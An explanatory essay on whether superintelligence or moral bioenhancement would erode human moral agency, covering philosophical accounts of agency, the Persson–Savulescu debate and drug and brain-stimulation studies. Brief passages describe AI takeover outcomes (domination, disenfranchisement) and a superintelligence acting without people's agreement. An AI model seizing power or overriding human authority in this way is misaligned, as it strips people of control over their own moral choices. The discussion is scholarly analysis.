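# Whether superintelligence or human enhancement would preserve or erode human moral agency

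## What moral agency is and the ways it can be lost

Moral agency is the ability to understand moral reasons, to act on them and to answer for what one does. Two possible future technologies have led philosophers to ask whether people could lose this ability or stop using it. One is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. The other is human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities or traits beyond what health requires. Some writers hope that wiser machines or improved people would overcome the cruelty and short-sightedness found throughout human history. Others fear that people would become unable or unwilling to act morally, or that nobody would need them to.

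Whether people would keep their moral agency is a separate question from whether AI might kill everyone or seize power by force. Machines that did exactly what their makers intended, and enhancements with no side effects, could still leave people with very little to decide. How bad that would be depends on what people lose, and "agency" can mean several different things.

### Agents and patients

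An agent takes in information, forms goals and plans, and acts on them. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, reserves the term "moral agent" for a being that can also take responsibility for what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether this requires things such as free will and consciousness, but it clearly requires some understanding of moral rules and some ability to follow them. A healthy adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient, which is a being to whom others owe moral duties whether or not it can act morally itself.

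The requirements of knowledge and control go back to two excuses for bad conduct that Aristotle allowed in *Nicomachean Ethics*. One is compulsion, as when a wind carries a man off. The other is ignorance of the circumstances, as when someone gives a man a drink to save him and the drink kills him. Modern philosophers restate these excuses as conditions, holding that a person is responsible for an act only if she had enough control over it and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing.

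In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill under Mary, who falls and breaks an arm. If someone had shoved John's hand against the button, he would have lacked control. If he thought it was a light switch, he lacked knowledge, which normally excuses him unless his ignorance was his own fault because he ignored a sign explaining what the button did. To meet the knowledge condition, John must be aware of what he is doing, of its possible consequences, and either that it is wrong or at least of the features that make it wrong. Some philosophers add that he must believe he had an alternative.

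Infants and most animals can cause outcomes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out, causing an outcome is different from being morally responsible for it. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) names four capacities that a moral agent needs: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Toddlers act intentionally but lack moral concepts. Aristotle made nearly the same distinction. He thought that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice results from deliberation. Babies and dogs can still suffer, which on most views is enough to make them moral patients.

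People who lost their agency altogether would be in the same position, and philosophers disagree about what else they would lose. In the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), the philosopher Tom Regan reads Kant as holding that only moral agents are ends in themselves. Regan himself gives moral patients the same right to respectful treatment as agents. People who could no longer act morally would therefore keep every claim they now have to respectful treatment on Regan's view, but on the Kantian view they would lose what made them worthy of respect.

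How easily a being could lose moral agency also depends on how demanding the concept is. Haksar's *Moral agents* (1998) calls the Kantian sense the most stringent, and by that standard psychopaths, collectives and robots are at best "quasi-moral". Semler's standard is also fairly demanding, but she argues that a being could meet it without conscious experience. If she is right, a machine that feels nothing could be a moral agent, and moral agency could outlast human moral agency. Such a machine might be a moral agent without being a moral patient, if only beings that can feel are patients.

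### A status or a muscle

Most philosophers treat agency as a status that a being either has or lacks. Danaher notes that if humans always have this status, robots cannot take it away, which makes it hard to explain how technology could threaten agency. He accepts that people will probably keep the status, but the capacities behind it (understanding, rationality, the power to act in the world) vary with age, illness and surroundings, and people also differ in how much they care to use them. His example of someone with a high degree of agency is a philosophy student who reads an argument for giving to charity, examines it critically, finds it sound and reorganises her life around it. Someone who is seriously ill may for a while do little more than receive care. Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes without exercise.

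The views that moral agency is all-or-nothing and that it comes in degrees are less opposed than they look. Philosophers of equality, including Kirby, discuss "range properties", which are all-or-nothing but depend on traits that come in degrees. John Rawls used the example of a circle, in which every point is equally inside, however near the edge. Moral agency may work like this. Anyone above some threshold of understanding and self-control counts fully as an agent, with all the rights and liabilities that follow, but one person above the threshold can be far better at moral judgment than another. Criminal law already uses both ideas. It sorts defendants into the sane and the insane, but many common-law countries also recognise diminished responsibility, a partial defence for sane killers whose minds were impaired.

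If the threshold for moral agency is as low as ordinary practice suggests, only a drastic intervention would push a healthy adult below it. The more realistic danger is that people remain moral agents by any legal or philosophical test but become bad at exercising their agency, or out of practice.

### Capacity, exercise, effect and authority

Moral agency has four parts that can be lost separately. Capacity is the ability to judge and act morally, and exercise is the use of that ability. Effect is the influence a person's moral judgments have on what happens, and authority is the final say over moral questions. Aristotle distinguished capacity from exercise. He observed that a person could have virtue while asleep or through a lifetime of inactivity, and that nobody would call such a life happy. He added that the crown at the Olympic Games goes to those who compete, not to the strongest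 person present.

A woman sedated for an operation makes no judgments and takes no actions, so she is not exercising her moral agency or having any new effect through it. She has lost the capacity in the sense that nothing she could try would let her use it in the next hour, but in the ordinary sense she still has it, just as a sleeping pianist can still play the piano. She also keeps her authority, since the surgeons must act within the consent she gave beforehand and she can change the plan when she wakes. If the sedation were permanent, it would be hard to argue that she kept either, and a capacity she could never use again would be worth little to her.

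An heir whose trustees and lawyers settle every matter before it reaches him never decides anything, although he is awake, sane and in charge. They would carry out any order he gave, so he has capacity and authority, and he could have effect whenever he liked. But his position is unstable if another of Aristotle's claims is true, that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn their trade by building. The heir would then lose some of his capacity through disuse, and his judgment would be poor when he finally needed it. This empirical claim is plausible, but comparing judgment to a muscle does not prove it.

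The third case is a voter who studies the candidates, weighs what each would do to people worse off than herself, and casts a ballot that the officials throw away. Her capacity is intact and she has exercised it. Others can praise or blame her for her choice, and on paper she has her share of authority, but her vote has no effect. It matters a good deal whether she knows this. Aristotle held that people choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about, so spectators can wish for a certain athlete to win a contest but cannot choose it. A voter who knows her ballot will be thrown away is in the same position. She may still have opinions about the election, but it is doubtful that she is still deciding anything. A loss of effect, once people notice it, therefore tends to reduce how much they exercise their capacity.

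Last, an official must stop a family's welfare payments because a computer system has classified them as cheating. She has read the file and thinks the classification is wrong. She has the capacity for moral agency and exercises it, and in a crude causal sense she has an effect, because the payments stop when she signs, but she has no authority. Danaher uses the term "rubber stamp" for a slightly different official, who may overrule the system but cannot follow its reasoning and is not inclined to question it. That official has authority on paper but has lost most of the exercise of agency, because she barely meets the knowledge condition. A right of refusal would help the first official but do almost nothing for the second, who needs an explanation she can understand and time to read it. The first official still bears some responsibility, because she could refuse and lose her job. Her position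 is close to that of Aristotle's captain, who acts voluntarily when he throws cargo overboard in a storm, though he would never do it in calm weather.

People can also obey someone a great deal without losing their authority. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and the coach works for their good, so it would be odd to say that he disempowers them. By the same reasoning, people who let a machine decide but can take the decision back keep the final say, at least while they can still tell when to use it.

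Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, and he separates three results: "domination" (illegitimate control over people), "incapacitation" (loss of the ability to build a good daily life), and "disenfranchisement" (loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation). Disenfranchisement puts the whole species in the voter's position. It can also happen without a seizure of power. Bales mentions in passing that AI could make the world so complicated that people struggle to understand it or to shape what happens in it.

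### Enhancement and superintelligence

Writers on human enhancement usually mean biomedical methods such as drugs, surgery, implants and genetic change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines such a method as an enhancement by how people use it. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The boundary is blurry, since a vaccine raises resistance to disease above its natural level and few people object, but it is good enough for most purposes.

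Physical enhancement aims at strength, endurance, appearance or a longer life. Cognitive enhancement aims at memory, attention or reasoning, and emotional enhancement at mood, as when a healthy person takes a drug to feel more cheerful. Moral enhancement aims to make people more generous or more just, for example. Its biomedical form, moral bioenhancement, acts on moral conduct directly, but the other kinds of enhancement can affect it too. A person who reasons better may also understand moral questions better, and a person who is always cheerful might stop noticing other people's distress. Such trade-offs are normal because each intervention changes particular traits and leaves the rest of the person as they were.

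No AI system yet fits the definition of superintelligence. In 2024, Bales could cite games, protein structures and the rapid production of text and images as the areas where machines outdid people. As of December 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes the machine-checked proof. Experts still beat AI systems at some kinds of work, such as judging research proposals.

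### Three meanings of "loss of humanity"

People who fear these technologies often say that humanity is at stake, and they may mean any of three things. The first is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. The second is the loss of typical human traits, such as ageing, a quick temper or a special love for one's own children. The third is the loss of what humans value, such as knowledge, art, friendship and justice.

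Much of what people value could outlast the human species. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, points out that if humanity consists in certain abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. Digital successors who made music, did science and treated one another fairly would be an example. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that this makes "I oppose human extinction" ambiguous, because many futurists count such successors as human and so would not call the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* an extinction. In Salon (2023), Torres distinguished "terminal" extinction, in which the species dies out for good, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, and "normative" extinction, in which it has successors but they lack some attribute that matters.

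Typical human traits could disappear while the species and its values survived. If a gene therapy ended ageing and the desire for revenge, for example, the people who took it would still belong to the species and could still love their friends and write novels.

Finneron-Burns illustrates the third kind of loss with a scenario called "Hell on Earth", in which everyone alive leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. The species survives and its members' natures are unchanged, but no one flourishes. She notes that if flourishing is part of what humanity is, humanity has ended, but if flourishing is only what makes humanity valuable, humanity continues and the main reason for preserving it is gone.

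Moral agency belongs to the second list and, for many people, to the third as well. Another of Finneron-Burns's cases, "The Stupid Virus", illustrates this with an infection that removes everyone's ability to reason, turning a species of moral agents into moral patients without anyone dying. The lists also overlap because some people value the human species for its own sake. For them, its end would be a loss even if its successors were admirable in every way.

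### The main positions

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that human moral dispositions are too weak for a world with modern weapons and a changing climate, and that researchers should look for biomedical ways to strengthen them. John Harris answers that virtue needs the "freedom to fall", a phrase he takes from Milton. He argues that a device like Persson and Savulescu's imagined God Machine, which stops people from forming gravely wrong intentions, would abolish that freedom. Leon Kass and other critics of enhancement want to preserve existing human traits, including some limitations.

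Some philosophers think people should defer to AI once it judges moral questions better than humans do. Others object that accepting a right answer on trust leaves a person without moral understanding. Danaher fears that people will become passive as machines take over the important work. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment expect humans to lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power. Others think well-designed AI can help people while leaving decisions to them. Nick Bostrom argues that people could live well even in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Some would welcome the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by superior successors, a view that Torres classes as a form of "pro-extinctionism".

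## Human moral limitations as a reason for change

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu first argued for moral bioenhancement in a 2008 article. They think people's moral dispositions evolved to suit a way of life that technology has since ended. They developed this argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

1. Human moral dispositions evolved in small groups whose tools could affect only their immediate surroundings.
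2. Technology now allows a few people to do enormous harm on purpose, and billions of people to do it together without meaning to.
3. Moral dispositions have changed very little in the meantime, and they are too weak and too narrow to prevent such harm.
4. Moral education improves them too slowly.
5. They have a biological basis, so drugs, genetic changes or brain devices could in principle strengthen them.
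6. People should therefore look for such methods and use any that work, alongside education.

Persson and Savulescu draw a modest conclusion, conceding that the research might succeed too late or never, and that biomedical methods may turn out no better than education.

### The power to do harm

Premise 2 depends on the claim that harming people is easier than helping them to the same extent. John Harris, who supports most other kinds of human enhancement, called this "manifestly absurd". Someone who stops a terrorist saves everyone the terrorist would have killed, and a vaccine that eradicates a disease probably saves at least as many people as the disease had killed. Persson and Savulescu (2011) answer in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that people rarely get the chance to save a crowd, because the crowd must already be in danger, while almost any driver could kill several people today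 by steering into a crowd. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, but English colonists could spread the disease with infected blankets. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stay up and falls if one is removed.

Their answer is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they want. If the danger comes from a tiny malicious minority, making the average person more altruistic would do little to reduce it. The treatment would have to reach nearly every potential mass murderer, who are the people least likely to volunteer. Moral bioenhancement looks more promising against harms that everyone contributes to, such as climate change, where a modest change in most people would add up.

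### Four limitations

The first limitation is that altruism is strongest towards kin and friends. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) write that people care most about their children and siblings, less about those they deal with regularly, and hardly at all about strangers. They also think most people's concern is too weak overall, so removing a prejudice against foreigners would not by itself make anyone generous to them.

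People are also biased towards the near future. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this helped our ancestors survive, since the most urgent threats are usually the closest. The bias affects how people treat themselves as well as others, as when they put off a visit to the dentist. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports surveys of about 3,000 households that asked people to choose between programmes that would save different numbers of lives at different times. The median respondent treated saving 45 people in 100 years as equal to saving one person today. That figure probably overstates the bias. Some respondents may have assumed that future medicine would find other ways to save people, and *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (Frederick, 2003) found that how much people discounted future lives depended heavily on the wording of the question.

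Third, sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. One child in front of us can move us as much as a crowd, and a crowd we only read about may hardly move us at all. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. However, the questionnaire also described all three figures as small percentages of the bird population, so some people may have judged the share instead of the number.

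The last limitation is the feeling that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people would feel terrible about stealing a poor man's last £50 but feel little about failing to send £50 to a charity that would help him. Persson and Savulescu trace this to a primitive sense of responsibility based on causation. This sense also weakens in large groups, where people can't identify the harm they each caused. For example, no driver can point to the damage done by her own exhaust.

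It is unclear how many of these traits are faults. Many philosophers hold that killing is worse than letting die and that parents may favour their own children. Persson and Savulescu reject the distinction between acts and omissions but admit that this is controversial. They partly avoid the dispute by defining moral enhancement as strengthening people's motivation to do what they already think is just and beneficial. Under that definition, someone who sincerely believes he owes strangers nothing could be enhanced and still not give to them.

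Climate change involves all four limitations. Its worst effects will fall on huge numbers of people who are far away or not yet born, and each polluter's contribution is too small to notice. Persson and Savulescu therefore expect democracies to fail to deal with it. The jury theorem, which defenders of democracy sometimes cite, supports majority voting only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if shared biases reduce each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Neither figure is realistic, because real voters share newspapers and party loyalties, so their errors are not independent.

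### How much the distant past matters

The evolutionary history in premise 1 is less certain than Persson and Savulescu suggest. In *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021) point out that some living hunter-gatherers belong to networks about ten times larger than the usual estimate of 150 people. Archaeologists have not found evidence of widespread war between groups in the period when most human evolution took place. Persson and Savulescu cite the high murder rate among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, but this group grows crops, so it is a poor guide to how people lived before farming.

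Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio also warn that human behaviour is flexible enough for almost anyone to find a "mismatch" that suits their politics. The economist Friedrich Hayek, for example, dismissed the demand for a just distribution of wealth as a leftover instinct that endangers free markets.

These criticisms weaken the argument less than they might seem to. If people today care too little about future generations, that is a problem whether they inherited the attitude from hunter-gatherers or picked it up last century. How easily the attitude can change is what matters, and a trait's age does not determine that. Some evolved traits vary a great deal with upbringing, and some cultural habits last for centuries. Premises 3 and 4 therefore need support from present-day evidence.

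### Better reasoning

Harris thinks people who behave badly mostly lack knowledge and good reasoning. In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, he argues that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement, now and for the foreseeable future, are familiar ones such as education, socialisation and parental supervision. His main example is racism, which rests on false beliefs, and he thinks education can defeat it. He also expects a great deal from cognitive enhancement, since cleverer people could deal with dangers of every kind, including those caused by stupidity and carelessness.

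Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Harris accepts that people suffer from weakness of will, but says the remedy is something like "stiffening the sinews", which is not moral enhancement. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) answer that the metaphor can only mean stronger motivation, which is what they proposed. Someone who agrees that he should help the global poor but spends the money on himself does not need another argument. Psychopaths are a harder case for Harris, because some seem to understand that they ought to help but feel no sympathy.

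This reply defeats the claim that better reasoning is always enough, but reasoning may still produce most moral improvement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that the two kinds of enhancement cannot be cleanly separated, because making someone a better thinker partly involves aiming at moral goods. But the historical evidence for Harris's view is thin. Its supporters say that reasoning leads to moral progress by exposing inconsistencies, as when people who believe in equal rights notice that they deny them to women. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) argues that nobody yet knows whether reasoning has this effect. This uncertainty is also a problem for Persson and Savulescu, since they rely on reasoning to direct the stronger sympathy they want to produce.

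### Moral progress through institutions

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), challenge premise 4 more directly. Persson and Savulescu had argued that moral progress since the Buddha and Socrates has lagged far behind technical progress. Their evidence is that people still learn from ancient ethics, while ancient physics is obsolete. This evidence is weak, because old teachings could remain instructive even if people had become much better at following them. Buchanan and Powell think people have improved a great deal, mostly in the last 250 years. Britain abolished the slave trade and then slavery across its empire at considerable cost, and many countries now spend heavily on people with severe disabilities, who have no power to demand it. Human genes can hardly have changed in that time, so the same inherited dispositions must be compatible with very different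 moralities.

They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect predators. On this theory, people become hostile when they grow up with signs of danger such as infectious disease, scarcity or propaganda about other groups. Secure societies with courts, trade and good public health remove those signs, which allows people to reflect on their norms and extend them to outsiders. Economic growth may also help. The details are uncertain, because Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio cite cross-cultural research that casts doubt on disease and competition as triggers.

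Institutions can also improve conduct without changing anyone's character. Contract law makes selfish people keep their promises, and Buchanan and Powell say the threat of punishment affects behaviour far more than any drug yet tested. They add that much American opposition to climate policy comes from false beliefs about the science, and that drugs could not correct those beliefs.

Persson and Savulescu accept much of this, but they distinguish what societies declare from what their members do. The European Union recognises animals as sentient beings, but its farmers breed and kill billions of them for food. Few rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The water-flea theory also does not easily explain nepotism, which is common even among the wealthy and secure, or the neglect of future generations, who pose no threat. Buchanan and Powell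 answer that institutions can restrain these tendencies too, through rules against favouritism and laws that make companies pay for later damage.

Such laws need political support, and this is where Persson and Savulescu's case is most persuasive. Voters who care little about people in 2150 are unlikely to elect politicians who would tax them for those people's benefit. In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) doubt that unenhanced people will develop a lasting concern for the distant future. But moral bioenhancement faces the same obstacle. Governments would have to agree to a worldwide programme, pay for it and perhaps enforce it. Buchanan and Powell argue that a culture capable of all that would be strong enough to solve the original problems.

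The two sides disagree more about priorities than about research. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to biomedical methods, and Persson and Savulescu do not claim that such methods would work better than institutions. Since institutions have a record of success and moral bioenhancement has none on this scale, most of the effort should go to institutions for now.

### Flawed improvers

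If human moral judgment is as poor as Persson and Savulescu believe, people with poor judgment would have to design moral enhancement, decide who receives it and prevent its misuse. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) presents this as a dilemma. Policies written before the enhancement would reflect their writers' moral defects, but it would be reckless to enhance people before agreeing on any policies.

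Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that people have some moral motivation, but too little at the moment of temptation. In a "cool hour" a person may see that they should fly less, predict that they will give in when a cheap flight comes up, and take something beforehand to strengthen their resolve. The first improvements would then make further ones more likely. Persson and Savulescu admit that they have no satisfactory solution to the wider problem, but point out that it also affects education and legal reform.

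The cool-hour reply works only for someone who already knows his fault and treats only himself, not for people who see nothing wrong with their conduct or for officials who choose treatments for others. In education, parents and schools make different mistakes, and children often grow up to criticise what they learned. A uniform drug programme might lack these safeguards and could give everyone the same defect at once.

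### From better people to better machines

Persson and Savulescu call moral bioenhancement a field in its infancy, while AI has improved quickly. Anyone who accepts that human morality is too narrow, that the danger is urgent and that education is slow may therefore place their hopes in superintelligence instead. A machine has no children to favour, and its designers could, in theory, make it count a death in 2126 the same as a death today, and a million deaths as a million times worse than one. But morally flawed people would still choose its aims, and it might learn their biases from what they write.

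Moral enhancement and superintelligence differ in whose judgment they improve. If a moral drug worked as intended, a woman who took it would feel more sympathy for a stranger in need, and she would decide to help. If a superintelligence decided for her, the stranger might get better help while her own judgment stayed the same. Persson and Savulescu similarly deny that a hypothetical brain mechanism that overrode any decision to do wrong would count as moral enhancement, because it would not strengthen the person's motivation to do right.

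Their emphasis on motivation also makes it hard to see how the machine could remain an adviser. Scientists have warned voters about climate change for decades, and on Persson and Savulescu's account the warnings fail largely because voters care too little about the people who will suffer. Voters could ignore a superintelligence for the same reason. Unless it were far more persuasive than the scientists, it could solve the problem only by acting without the voters' agreement, and people would then lose their authority over moral questions. If people instead mainly lack knowledge and good reasoning, as Harris thinks, a machine could help them a great deal by supplying facts and pointing out mistakes, while leaving the decision to them.

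## What drugs, genes and brain devices can do to moral behaviour

Persson and Savulescu want treatments that make people care more about others, while Harris expects more from treatments that make them reason better. No drug or device reliably does either yet. Some drugs change how people behave in laboratory games for a few hours. Researchers have tested the best-known claims several times.

### Aversion to causing harm

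Citalopram is a common antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Molly Crockett and colleagues gave it to healthy volunteers and asked them to judge moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill an innocent person to save five others. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), they report that the drug made people more likely to judge the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. The volunteers also rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram when they played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The design was sound, since the volunteers also took a placebo and a comparison drug without knowing which was which, but the study had only 24 volunteers, according to NEJM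 Clinician.

People's answers about imaginary killings are also a poor guide to what they would do. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, therefore had each participant make 172 choices that traded real money for themselves against real, mildly painful electric shocks. The shocks would go to the participant in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

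The researchers modelled the value of an offer as (1 − κ)m − κs, with a further adjustment for people's dislike of losses. Here m is the extra money, s is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) measures the person's aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. The break-even payment is κ/(1 − κ) per shock, so if m is in pounds, someone with a κ of 0.3 would want at least about 43p per shock.

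In the first of two studies, 89 people took either citalopram or a placebo. Those on the placebo would give up 35p to prevent a shock to themselves and 44p to prevent one to the stranger. Those on citalopram would give up 60p and 73p, and over the session they chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. In the second study, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. Unlike the placebo group, people on levodopa did not show clearly more concern for the stranger than for themselves, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than the placebo group did. The levodopa result is weaker because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

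Citalopram had a large effect, but it made participants more reluctant to cause pain in general and hardly more altruistic. It raised the amount of money they would give up to prevent pain by about the same proportion whether they or a stranger would feel it, so they did not start to care more about the stranger relative to themselves. Both citalopram experiments tested a single dose, so we can't tell from them what years of treatment would do.

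### Trust and loyalty to one's group

Oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray, has a worse record. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that it made people entrust more money to a stranger. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to reproduce the result by 2015. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015), Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues twice tried and failed to reproduce one of the largest effects in the field, on whether people would leave open an envelope containing private information.

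Fehr then joined a much larger test of 677 men, which Declerck, Boone and colleagues discuss in *What makes us trust another person?* The team preregistered its analysis and gave up the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Kroll and colleagues tested another 211 people for *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior* and pooled the results with those of 321 people from the Declerck study. They concluded that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

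Oxytocin may still increase trust in people who are less trusting to begin with. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes an August 2026 experiment on 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire. Those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those who took a placebo, as the researchers had predicted. But Kroll and colleagues had looked for a link between oxytocin's effect and people's initial level of trust and found none. The new result comes partly from researchers who made the original claim, so it needs independent confirmation, and nobody knows yet whether it applies to women.

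More trust would have drawbacks in any case, because trusting people are easier to cheat. Oxytocin may also strengthen loyalties that are already too narrow. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (De Dreu, Greer and colleagues, 2011) reported that oxytocin increased favouritism towards people's own group and, to a lesser extent, hostility to outsiders. One of the paper's experiments, described in National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, had only 66 participants, all white Dutch men. In another experiment, described in Yong's *Oxytocin Boosts Dishonesty*, people given oxytocin lied more when the lies helped their group.

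These findings have not held up well either. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, call research on oxytocin and group conflict inconsistent, because the hormone made people more aggressive towards outsiders in some studies and kinder to them in others. If the effect depends on the person and the situation, a government could not improve a whole population's conduct by giving everyone the same spray.

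### Empathy and brain stimulation

MDMA, or ecstasy, has a small effect on empathy that looks more reliable. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* (Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues, 2025) combined placebo-controlled trials in healthy people. In four trials with 102 participants, the drug raised people's ratings of their empathy for someone in a photograph by 0.29 standard deviations. It did not make them better at telling what that person felt. Among a larger set of 294 participants, it slightly worsened recognition of fear. A man on MDMA might therefore feel warmer towards a friend and fail to notice that he is frightening her. People can also usually tell whether they have taken MDMA or a placebo, so some of the rise in empathy may come from expecting it.

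Beta blockers are similarly imprecise. According to BioEdge, Dubljevic and others found in a review that these heart drugs reduced racism but also blunted all other emotional responses.

Researchers can also stimulate the brain through the scalp with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. They usually target the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that may help people restrain selfish impulses. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* combined 37 studies of this region. At face value, exciting it made people less selfish and inhibiting it made them more selfish. However, there was strong evidence that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and after a correction for this the data favoured no effect by about four to one. An earlier analysis, *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, had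 found small effects and little sign of publication bias. The question is still open, but the case for a real effect now looks weak.

In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) tried to synchronise two brain regions instead of exciting one. The study had 44 participants, according to Nautilus' *Can Zapping Our Brains Make Us Less Selfish?* (2026), who repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. They picked the more generous division 16% of the time under the active current and 15% under a sham. The reported p-value of 0.028 fits a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give a value close to 0.06. The increase came specifically from choices in which the stranger was already getting more than the participant, so it is hard to see it as a great moral advance.

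### Better behaviour and better people

Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that even if a drug reliably made people less aggressive, that alone would not make them more moral. A sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would call it a moral enhancement. Changing people's feelings isn't enough either, since whisky may give a man the courage to do the right thing one night and something terrible the next.

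On many accounts of morality, a person must also act for the right reasons, and Sparrow takes this to mean that the person's motives must depend on the facts that justify the act. A woman who helps her neighbour because he is in need would not have felt moved to help in the same way if he had been fine. A drug that filled her with love for everyone would move her to help either way. Sparrow seems to doubt that a drug could make us "brave only in the service of a just cause".

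Suppose a foreman hits young workers, and one worker is angry enough to confront him and go to the police. Both take the drug. The foreman stops hitting people, which benefits his victims, but he still believes they deserve it. The worker still sees that the beatings are wrong, but without her anger she lets the matter drop. The drug has improved his conduct and worsened hers, without improving the moral judgment of either.

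The ultimatum game comes close to testing the worker's case. Someone who rejects an insulting offer gives up money to punish unfair treatment, and people on citalopram did this less often. In the 2010 experiment, the effects were also stronger in people with more empathy. If that result is right, citalopram might restrain the worker more than the foreman, which is the opposite of what most people would want.

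Harris and Sarah Chan gave Jasper Schuringa as a real example of justified aggression. Schuringa, a passenger on Flight 253, overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats, and Harris and Chan doubted that he would have done so if he had been more averse to harming people. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, reply that the other passengers were simply afraid, and that no experiment has shown that citalopram stops people from defending others. They add that if too much serotonin makes people worse, that is a reason to lower it rather than leave it alone. Evolution did not select its present level for moral effects, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if that level were the best one.

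They are right that the natural level of serotonin isn't correct just because it is natural. But their reply also means that nobody can tell whether to raise or lower serotonin without first deciding when people ought to harm others, which varies from case to case. Even a utilitarian who doesn't care about motives has to count the protests that an adjustment prevents as well as the beatings.

Sparrow's objection is much weaker in Persson and Savulescu's "cool hour" case, for example when a foreman who already knows that hitting people is wrong takes the drug to control his temper. Sparrow accepts that people who medicate themselves this way may gain control over their lives. Whether imposing such a drug on others reduces freedom is a separate question.

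### Does intelligence make people behave better?

If moral conduct depends on telling justified anger from cruelty, better reasoning might help more than stronger or weaker feelings. The best evidence on intelligence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or betray the other. For example, each might earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while someone who betrays a cooperator earns 5. In a single round, betrayal always earns more. But if each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts four rounds on average. If a betrayed player also never cooperates again, steady cooperation earns 12 points on average, while betrayal in the first round earns 5 and then about 3 more. A player has to look past the immediate gain to see that cooperation is the better plan.

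Garett Jones (2008), in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?*, compared experiments at many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score, a rough measure of ability. Universities differ in many other ways that could affect cooperation, so *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had high and low scorers play separately. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose among the high scorers and fell among the low scorers. When the researchers made future rounds less likely, so that cooperation paid less, the difference disappeared.

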